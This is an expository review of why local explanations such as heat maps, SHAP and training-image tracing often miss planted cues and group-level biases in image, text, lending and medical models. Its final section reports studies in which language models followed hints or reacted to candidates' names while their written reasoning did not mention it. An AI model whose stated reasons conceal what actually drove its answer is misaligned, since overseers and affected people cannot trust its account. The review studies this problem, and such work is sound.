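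The conclusion may still be right, but these scores cannot establish it without a baseline. Two normal networks that start from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps. If the similarity between those maps is also about 0.37, the score gives no information about the tag. The paper's tables do not include this comparison. In the 2020 experiment with wrong labels, maps from two networks had a similarity of at least 0.73, which suggests that 0.37 is a real difference. However, that experiment used different images and networks, so this evidence is not conclusive.

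Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measures on related grounds. They simulated an ideal heat map, which always marks what the network uses, and a useless one made of random noise. The ideal map scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish them. This result depends on how SSIM is computed. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the two teams evidently set up the calculation differently. But the objection that the scores lack a meaningful zero point holds either way.

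Their alternative is to train a classifier to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. If the classifier minimises its average log loss in bits, the lowest loss it can reach is

1 − D_JS(explanations from spurious networks, explanations from normal networks)

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. It is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations, and the classifier then does no better than a coin. It is 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Since real classifiers fall short of the ideal loss, Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy instead, with 0.5 as the chance level. On this score the simulated noise gets 0.512 and the ideal heat map 0.823.

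For the main experiment, they used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites (two-dimensional) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional). The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The explanations were Integrated Gradients heat maps, lists of influential training examples, and extracted concepts.

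All three contained information about the cue. On dSprites, the accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for heat maps and 0.80 to 0.89 for influential examples. On 3dshapes, heat maps revealed the faulty networks almost every time, with accuracies of 0.99 to 1.00, even for pictures that did not contain the cue and came from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would let a person recognize that the network was faulty.

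These results show that an absent cue can leave a trace in a heat map, but they offer the engineer little help. The classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks with the same cue it had to detect, so the cue was unknown only in that it was missing from some of the pictures. To copy the method, the engineer would have to suspect tags already, train dozens of networks that rely on them and dozens that do not, and then compare their maps. Pasting a tag into an X-ray would be a much quicker way to test that suspicion. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training, since a network trained on many noisy pictures may have smoother gradients everywhere, whether or not it relies on the noise.

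A person may therefore not notice a difference that a statistic detects. SSIM and the classifier both compare a map with maps from other networks, but the engineer has one network and no sound copy of it. She would have to look at a single map of an untagged knee and see that something is wrong with it.

The 2022 paper's user study gives more direct evidence about people. Two hundred participants judged dog-breed models, and about half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw a model's predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the 2020 study. The table shows the median ratings.

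| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Spurious model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no unwarned group conclusively rejected the spurious model, and that only the TCAV group did among warned participants. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations than this conclusion suggests. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point below the normal model's, while those without explanations gave both models a median of 4. The paper marks the unwarned ratings of the spurious model as statistically significant for all three types of explanation.

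But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants hesitated without rejecting the model. Influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they didn't help participants tell the two models apart. The medians also can't show whether participants noticed the cue or just found the explanations confusing. A hospital could not rely on a median rating of 3 to stop a faulty model, and for SmoothGrad this was true even with a warning.

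### Known changes to photographs

In these experiments the networks could, to some extent, use both the planted cue and the real subject, so it is hard to say what a correct map looks like. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to the 2020 experiment with birds against skies and dogs in bamboo. They found that a network trained on that dataset could also classify the animals without their backgrounds, so a map that highlights the animal is not necessarily wrong.

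They solve this by making everything except the cue useless for predicting the label. They keep each training label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so no classifier can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r from the original image. With r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the label. They then alter only the images whose final label is positive. If a network classifies nearly everything correctly, it must be using the alteration.

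They applied this to photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, using five alterations: a watermark, blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, and pixel noise. Of 100 networks, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of the attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, where a random map would have placed 40 per cent.

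Each method's performance depended on the alteration, so a user cannot know in advance whether to trust it. SHAP improved as the watermark became larger, but no method reliably found the less visible alterations, where people most need help. A network's reliance on the cue must have increased as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP maps of watermarks showed this clearly.

A network that has learned "watermark means positive" can classify a photograph as negative because it has no watermark. The correct map then highlights the empty corner where the watermark would have been. In practice, the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and default to "negative" without it. They add that methods like LIME, which hide parts of the image, can easily hide a watermark but can hardly create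 one.

Whether an absent tag gets a score also depends on what the method compares the image with. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a tag is present and 0 if not. For an untagged X-ray with a black corner, Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline gives the corner zero, as it does any black pixel. If SHAP treats the corner as one feature and 30 per cent of its baseline images carry a tag, it gives the corner 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. This score is informative, but the engineer would see a coloured patch over an empty corner and would still have to guess what was missing.

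Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known cue and check whether their chosen method highlights it. This is sensible advice and would expose a method that cannot find tags, but it would not show that the method can find a cue nobody has thought to test.

Faces raise a similar problem to blur, because one region can show several properties. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, varying the proportion of men and women in each class. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map by weighting the activations of a late layer by their gradients. For each network they inspected 200 maps and counted those that focused on the face, the hair or other features associated with gender.

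The four networks with unbalanced training data produced between 36 and 40 suspicious maps, and the balanced network produced 32. These counts differed little, even though the accuracy gap between subgroups was 25.9 percentage points for the most biased network and only 2.0 for the balanced one. A highlighted face does not show whether the network used the person's gender or something else about the face. Tong and Kagal point out that one could correct for the 32 maps as background noise, but only with access to an unbiased model.

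### Shortcuts in text

Text should be easier for feature attribution than blur, because words have clearer boundaries. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three kinds of word-based shortcut in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest, a single made-up word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another special word is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two made-up words comes first, and neither word predicts it alone. They based these shortcuts on real cases, such as film-review classifiers whose output depends mostly on a rating like "7 / 10" when the review contains one, though neither number means much on its own.

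The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with altered examples and trained BERT, a widely used language model, and an older LSTM network on the mixture. All the models trained this way classified at least 99.7 per cent of new shortcut examples correctly, while models without this training scored 50 per cent. The shortcut alone therefore determined the answer on those examples. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so someone using a normal test set would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

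Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the top-scoring words belonged to the shortcut and how far down the ranking they had to go to find all the shortcut words. They tested gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and LIME in many configurations. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The results also depended on details such as how to condense a word's many gradient values into one score and which baseline to use. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to actors' names could find evidence for or against the suspicion, depending on the method.

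The ordered pair also shows that an attribution method can score perfectly on such a test and still leave a person unaware that word order matters. An ideal attribution highlights A and B whichever comes first, because there is no separate word for their order. Someone who reads enough examples with both labels might work it out, but Bastings and colleagues doubt that people would spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. This is partly why they restrict their test to shortcuts made of words.

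Zhou and colleagues tested a subtler cue than made-up words. They took 12,000 beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their classifier used attention, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a summary, and people often read these weights as explanations. Because the labels were random, the classifier could reach its accuracy of over 97 per cent only by using the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, articles received on average 10.3 per cent of the attention while making up 7.9 per cent of the words, an excess too small for anyone to notice.

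Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better, and mostly found the articles. But when Zhou and colleagues added articles that had nothing to do with the label, the models sometimes selected those too. Such a model's prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may not affect it.

### Tracing an error back to the training images

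If the cue is missing from the test image, the engineer can look for it in the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep training images, left the test images unaltered, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often classified sheep without one as cows.

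When applied to one of these misclassified sheep images, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. A person would probably conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but still misclassified it. Grad-CAM could not highlight the red square because it wasn't in the image.

Their own method begins by ranking the training images. Let L be the loss and θ the network's weights. The gradient of L with respect to θ shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the loss on an image. If the gradients for a training image and a test image point in the same direction, learning from one also helps with the other. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

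S(train, test) = cos( ∇_θ L(train), ∇_θ L(test) )

A score near 1 means the training image was helpful, and a strongly negative score means it was harmful. Bacha and George then differentiate S with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a heat map of the parts that linked it to this test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with a red square, and the heat map highlighted the square.

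Adebayo and colleagues say that the user of a training-example ranking must start from a test image that contains the cue. Their quality metric, however, depends only on the class of the top-ranked images, so a row of sheep would count as a success whether or not each had a red square in the corner, although a person looking at the images would see the square.

The sheep experiment is a single illustration without numbers, and the bug was very easy to find in the training data. If all the sheep training images carry the square, anyone who looks at a few of them will see it, even without a ranking. Tracing would be more useful if only a small share of the training images carried the cue. Bacha and George varied this share in a second experiment, putting a patch on none to all of the dog images in a three-class task. As the share rose, the maps concentrated more on the patch. But they also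 put the patch into the test images (pictures of ships, which the network then classified as dogs), so the experiment does not measure how well tracing works when the cue is absent.

A more general check gives some reason to trust the maps. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image and trained the network on it for one more step. With the top 20 per cent of pixels, the loss on the test image was 0.16 lower than with a random 20 per cent. The advantage was statistically significant up to 60 per cent of pixels. So the maps identify parts of training images that matter to a test image, at least on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

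To use this method, the hospital's engineer needs the training X-rays, which a company that supplies only a finished model may not hand over. She also needs a revealing error to trace, such as an untagged patient with severe arthritis whom the network classified as healthy. If every sick patient in her test set has a tag, she will have no such error.

### Invisible in principle or only hard to see

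An explanation method cannot reveal an absent cue if it only runs the network on inputs without that cue. Suppose one network ignores tags, while another gives exactly the same scores on every untagged X-ray but answers "arthritis" whenever there is a tag. The engineer explains an untagged X-ray with a method that only runs the network on that image and on altered copies without a tag. Both networks return the same outputs, so the method must produce the same explanation for both, however much it is improved. Gradients do not help either, since a tiny change to the pixels does not create a tag.

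This argument has several exceptions. SHAP can fill in missing regions from other images, some of which may contain a tag. Tracing uses the training images. Real networks also differ from the imaginary pair because learning a cue can change how a network responds to unrelated pictures, a change that the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues detected. The cue is therefore detectable in principle from clean images, but so far only by comparing the network with many others whose faults are already known.

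Other cues have no specific location in the image, so a map of where the evidence is cannot tell them apart. If one network relies on the sharpness of the whole X-ray and another on its brightness, a correct heat map covers the whole image in both cases. If the engineer thinks of sharpness, she can easily test for it by blurring some sharp X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change.

The remaining cues vary in how hard they are to highlight, but each occupies a specific part of the image. A better attribution method could highlight a blurred background, a faint watermark, or the empty corner where a watermark belongs, although a person would still have to work out what the highlighted region means. A tag that is present in the inspected X-ray is the easiest case, and the main danger there is a false alarm.

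## Biases that exist only across a group of cases

Local explanations lack the information needed to find unequal error rates between groups of patients or systematic mistakes in a hospital's records, so a better attribution method would not fix the problem.

### Why explanations cannot determine a gap

Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP work from the model, one input and, in some cases, a baseline. They don't use the true label, and they use the person's group, such as sex or race, only if it is one of the model's inputs.

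A gap in error rates depends on exactly these two things. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, give three widely used definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in both groups. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people who get a favourable prediction. Predictive parity requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often. If Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true label and G the group, the violation of equal opportunity is

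gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Two populations can have the same inputs but different labels. For example, they may submit identical loan applications, but more of the refused applicants in one population would have repaid. A given model produces the same outputs for both, and the explanations are also the same if they use the same baseline. The gaps can still differ, so nobody can work out the gap for both populations from the explanations alone, even with an explanation for every applicant.

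Suppose a bank approves anyone whose score passes a threshold. Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay, and the bank approves 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B. All 50 refusals have the same truthful explanation, "score too low". But the true positive rates differ by 30 points, at 90 per cent for group A and 60 per cent for group B.

The gap can disappear if only the facts about repayment in group B change. If 34 of the 40 refused applicants and 6 of the 60 approved ones would have defaulted, group B would have 60 qualified applicants, 54 of them approved. That is 90 per cent, so the gap would be zero, although no score, decision or explanation would have changed. Changing only group membership can also remove the gap. If the original 200 qualified applicants were divided so that each group had 75 of the 150 approved ones and 25 of the 50 refused ones, the gap would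 be zero.

Statistical parity is a partial exception because it doesn't need true labels. Someone who knows each applicant's group can count the approvals in each group. She could recover the model's outputs from SHAP scores, which add up to the output minus the average output, but if she already has the outputs, she can make the count without any explanations.

Tong and Kagal tried to estimate the accuracy gaps of their doctor-and-nurse networks from heat maps. They used three measures. The one that most clearly separated the two most biased networks from the rest compared subgroups' error rates among cases with suspicious-looking maps, so it also used the true labels and each person's gender. Even with this information, it estimated a gap of 59.6 points for a network whose actual gap was 19.4.

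### Labels, protected attributes and proxies

A developer can take the true label into account by explaining the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, instead of its score. For a qualified applicant whom the bank refused, this explanation would attribute the high loss to the low score. Unlike an explanation of the score, it identifies the refusal as a mistake. It would still look the same for the 10 people in group A and the 40 in group B. Averaging these explanations by group can reveal a gap, but that is a comparison between groups, and it requires everyone's label and group.

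An explanation may also list a protected attribute, such as gender. Pradhan and colleagues describe a developer whose classifier predicts that a 34-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000 a year. The main reasons given by LIME or SHAP are her gender and her unmarried status. This is useful evidence, but it does not show the size of the gap between groups or where the bias came from. The classifier was trained on Adult, a standard dataset that reports household income for married people, so married men appear to earn more than they do. To trace the bias to its source, Pradhan and colleagues compute a fairness measure on test data and search for groups of training examples whose removal would reduce the unfairness.

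A protected attribute can also appear in explanations when there is no gap. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold for group B until 90 of its 100 qualified applicants pass. Group membership would now appear as a factor in explanations of these decisions, though it was absent when the gap was 30 points. The true positive rates are now equal, although people may object to the separate thresholds for other reasons. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations that highlighted protected features made the model seem less fair. Participants who saw it as less fair overrode it more often, even where this made the decisions less fair.

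Some unfairness exists in a single case. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) discusses a definition under which a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different protected group. A counterfactual test can check this directly if one knows which other features would also have changed. The argument about gaps does not apply to this kind of fairness. A model can also treat individuals unfairly without producing a gap between groups, because discrimination against some members of a group and in favour of others can cancel out in the group's average.

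The last objection is that people can recognise a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute. If an explanation shows that a postcode counted against an applicant, a reader who knows the city may guess that the model is using it as a stand-in for race. Goyal and colleagues tested this with loan profiles from Prosper, a lending website. They added either the applicant's gender or a university to each profile. Some of the universities were women's colleges, and the researchers trained the models to be biased against women or against applicants from these colleges. Participants saw ten profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers then told participants that the model favoured one gender, told some of them which universities were associated with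 women, and asked them to judge ten more profiles.

Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the profile showed gender, but not when it showed the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations agreed more with the biased predictions, so their decisions became less fair. For the university models, participants recognised the unfairness more often after learning about both the bias and the correlation, or after receiving part of this information with explanations. These participants also gave more favourable predictions to the disadvantaged group.

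Information about groups helped these participants. The ten profiles offered little of it. The model predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, so even a participant who counted would have found a difference of only one applicant, which is far too small to establish a bias. Someone who knows what a women's college is could in principle have been suspicious, and a local postcode may be easier to recognise as a proxy than a university. But recognising a proxy only gives a reader a possible bias to test for.

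### A label that measures the wrong thing

The best-known case of a mismeasured label comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified automatically. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

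The researchers had data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They first checked the predictions against actual costs and found almost no bias. At the median risk score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Then they compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

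The bias arose because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

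An explanation for a patient who narrowly missed the threshold might have listed low costs and few procedures in the previous year. It would have been correct and looked reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more. A developer could have read thousands of these explanations without seeing a problem. Comparing error rates by race against the recorded label would not have helped either, because the predictions matched that label about equally well for both groups. Comparing a second measure of health between Black and White patients with the same score exposed the fault.

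Doctors reviewing individual patients corrected little of the bias. For each patient above the 55th percentile of risk score, the patient's doctor received additional medical information and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with the same risk score would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors had no explanations of the algorithm, so this does not test such explanations directly, but it suggests that the bias is hard to notice one patient at a time, even with medical records.

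Changing the label worked much better. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the first model's highest-risk group and 26.7 per cent of the second's. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent.

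### A subgroup that nobody recorded

The hospital in the healthcare case knew its patients' race, but sometimes the data does not record the groups that matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem. Hidden stratification occurs when one label, such as "lung cancer", covers several visibly different kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. A model can then perform badly on one kind while its average performance looks excellent.

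Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors usually treat with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. They examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax (the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one) was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

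A local explanation could have given a useful hint here. On an X-ray with a drain, a good heat map might have highlighted the drain, and a radiologist would know that a treatment is no reason to diagnose the disease. An untreated case that the network missed had no drain to highlight, and a single miss might have passed for a difficult image. In fact, a radiologist found the problem by looking through the network's false positives and false negatives and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The same radiologist's labels for "drain" and "no drain" then let the researchers calculate the two AUCs. They would have needed these labels to measure the difference even with a perfect heat map.

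Other hidden subgroups have no suspicious cue. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1 per cent of all fractures in a test set of 643, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of those in the neck of the thigh bone. It may well have relied on the right part of the bone in each of these cases. Another network, tested on a collection of limb X-rays, had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist's review showed that the original "abnormal" label had included only 60 per cent of the degenerative cases, so poor labelling probably contributed to the lower AUC.

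Missing subgroup labels are still a problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes comparing recorded categories as the standard approach in medicine, and points out that this cannot detect failures caused by image properties that clinical records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the categories available to developers. Some methods search for unrecorded subgroups automatically, but a person still has to work out what the members of each subgroup have in common.

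Recorded categories can also mislead because they overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for the relationships among race, age, breast density and image findings. After this adjustment, architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern of breast tissue) was associated with more missed abnormalities, but race and density were not. Comparing results by race alone might have suggested the wrong cause, and an explanation of one mammogram would not have separated these factors.

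### The cost of reversing a refusal

Some local explanations tell a refused applicant what to change, which researchers call recourse. For an input x that the model f refuses, a method looks for the alternative x′ that f would accept and that takes the least effort to reach. This advice can be correct for every applicant and still require more effort from one group than from another.

*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) measures recourse as an applicant's distance from the model's decision boundary and trains classifiers to reduce the difference between groups. Distance is a rough measure of effort. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that tells one applicant to earn $500 more a month and another to stay in work for 24 more months. The second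 condition may be much harder for someone in insecure employment, which a reader cannot tell from either piece of advice alone.

Barrainkua and colleagues also object to averaging the cost only over people who were refused, because this ignores how many there are. Their alternative, which they call social burden, counts everyone in the group who is qualified:

burden = (average cost for qualified people who are refused) × (1 − true positive rate)

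In the bank example, suppose that reversing a refusal takes six months of saving on average in both groups, so recourse is equal by the usual measure. The burden per qualified applicant is still 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 months in group A and 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 months in group B. An applicant's own explanation would give the amount by which her score must rise, and it might be identical for someone in the other group. The fourfold difference appears only when someone compares the saving times and error rates of both groups.

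The researchers found a similar pattern with a classifier that Gupta and colleagues had designed to equalise recourse. On one dataset, refused people in the two groups had about the same average cost. When the calculation included everyone, one group had a clearly higher cost because the classifier refused more of its members.

Equalising one measure can also make another worse. On the Adult income data, Barrainkua and colleagues applied a standard correction that equalises true positive rates. It closed the gap between men and women, but only because both rates were zero. The burden on the worse-off group rose from 4.73 to 24.46 with one recourse method, although this figure varied greatly between runs. Their own method gives more weight in training to qualified people whose refusals would be costly to reverse. It lowered the burden to 2.59 without using gender in training. Someone debugging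 a model should therefore look at each group's rates and costs as well as the gaps between groups.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that research on fair recourse still concentrates on differences in cost.

### Whether explanations help people judge fairness

People who receive an explanation may find a decision fairer without having any evidence that it is. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether a human or a machine had made it. The bank could give such a reason to each of the 40 qualified people it refused in group B. If they reacted like the people in that study, the explanations would make complaints less likely while the gap stayed at 30 points.

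In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different type of explanation, which shows how biased a model is between ethnic groups. They asked 48 people without professional experience to grant or deny parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with recommendations from an AI system, and some with recommendations and a picture of the system's supposed bias. To keep the cases fair, the researchers attributed each real criminal history to a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman.

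With the fairness explanations, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but fairness improved only marginally compared with recommendations without explanations. The second comparison is the better test of the explanations because the recommendations were balanced by design and may have made the decisions fairer by themselves. The bias figures were simulated with a random number generator, so participants had no real bias to discover. The experiment gives some support for showing people group-level information when they decide, but it did not test whether they could find a bias from explanations of individual cases.

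## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

While someone has to apply SHAP or a similar method to explain a refusal by the bank's scoring model, a language model that handles loan applications can write out its reasons before each decision. This text, called a chain of thought, is a local explanation in words. Many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

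When a language model gives a reason for its answer, it generates that reason word by word, like any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the stated reason is the actual cause of the answer. Attribution scores can also mislead, but they are calculated from the model's outputs or gradients by a fixed formula.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the answer depends mainly on the second route, the reasoning may look plausible without representing the computation behind the answer.

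### Hints that change the answer

A counterfactual test can show that a stated reason leaves something out. If changing a property of the input changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention that property. Most experiments use a hint as the property. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They look only at the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and calculate

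faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For example, the correct answers in a prompt's worked examples might follow a positional pattern, or an authority figure might suggest an answer. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

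In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models, models trained to write long chains of thought. They inserted six types of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. One type was a user's remark about which answer seemed right, and another was code that appeared to reveal the grading. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

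Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), he examined the reasoning separately from the final answer shown to the user. Models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases, and in 11.8 per cent of these they mentioned the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the cases.

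These percentages depend partly on who judges whether a model has mentioned a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An informal replication on thirty models, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, did not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. A newer judge model rated the same transcripts as far more faithful than an older one did. The 25 and 39 per cent figures are therefore best read as rough, though no version of the test has found that models mention every hint they follow.

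Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits something may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. They sampled the reasoning many times for each question and counted how often at least one sample mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the rate was close to 90 per cent with 16 samples from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for two other models. Taking more samples hardly raised the rate when the hint was a metadata tag or a black square beside the suggested option. They also found that a hint can act partly through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it.

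The distinction matters for judging whether the stated steps contributed to the answer, but it is little help to a debugger, who misses the hint either way. If each transcript had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 transcripts would mention it about nine times in ten, but someone who read only one would usually find no mention of it.

### CVs that differ only in a name

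A bank or an employer would rarely put a hint in a prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a more natural cue, the candidate's name. They changed the names on real information technology CVs to suggest a Black or White man or woman, then had language models decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

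With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In one setting, three leading commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed this gap, but it returned when the researchers added the 10 per cent limit. Asking a model for written reasoning can therefore change its bias, and the reasoning can also fail to reveal that bias.

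To see whether the reasoning revealed the bias, the researchers searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. The decision on 63 CVs flipped when the demographic signal changed, and the reasoning did not acknowledge this for any of them.

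A new name can flip a borderline decision for reasons other than race or gender, so one flip does not prove that either caused it. The consistent direction of the flips is stronger evidence. The researchers also neutralised the directions associated with race and gender in the models' internal activations, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in the open models they tested. This suggests that the models were responding to what the names implied about the candidates.

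Removing names may not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni group, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from comparable, mostly White ones.

Later studies confirm that such gaps are common, but their direction varies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, for racial bias on 24,024 paired postings each. The direction of the bias reversed between model generations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a bias towards women in all five models tested on 60 Japanese CVs. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

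### From 50 to 54 per cent

A bias can exist without being visible in any transcript. Suppose a language model approves 50 per cent of a set of loan applications. Someone adds a sentence about the applicant's religion to each one, and approvals rise to 54 per cent. If the sentence never counts against anyone, 50 of every 100 applicants would have been approved anyway, and 4 were approved only because of the sentence.

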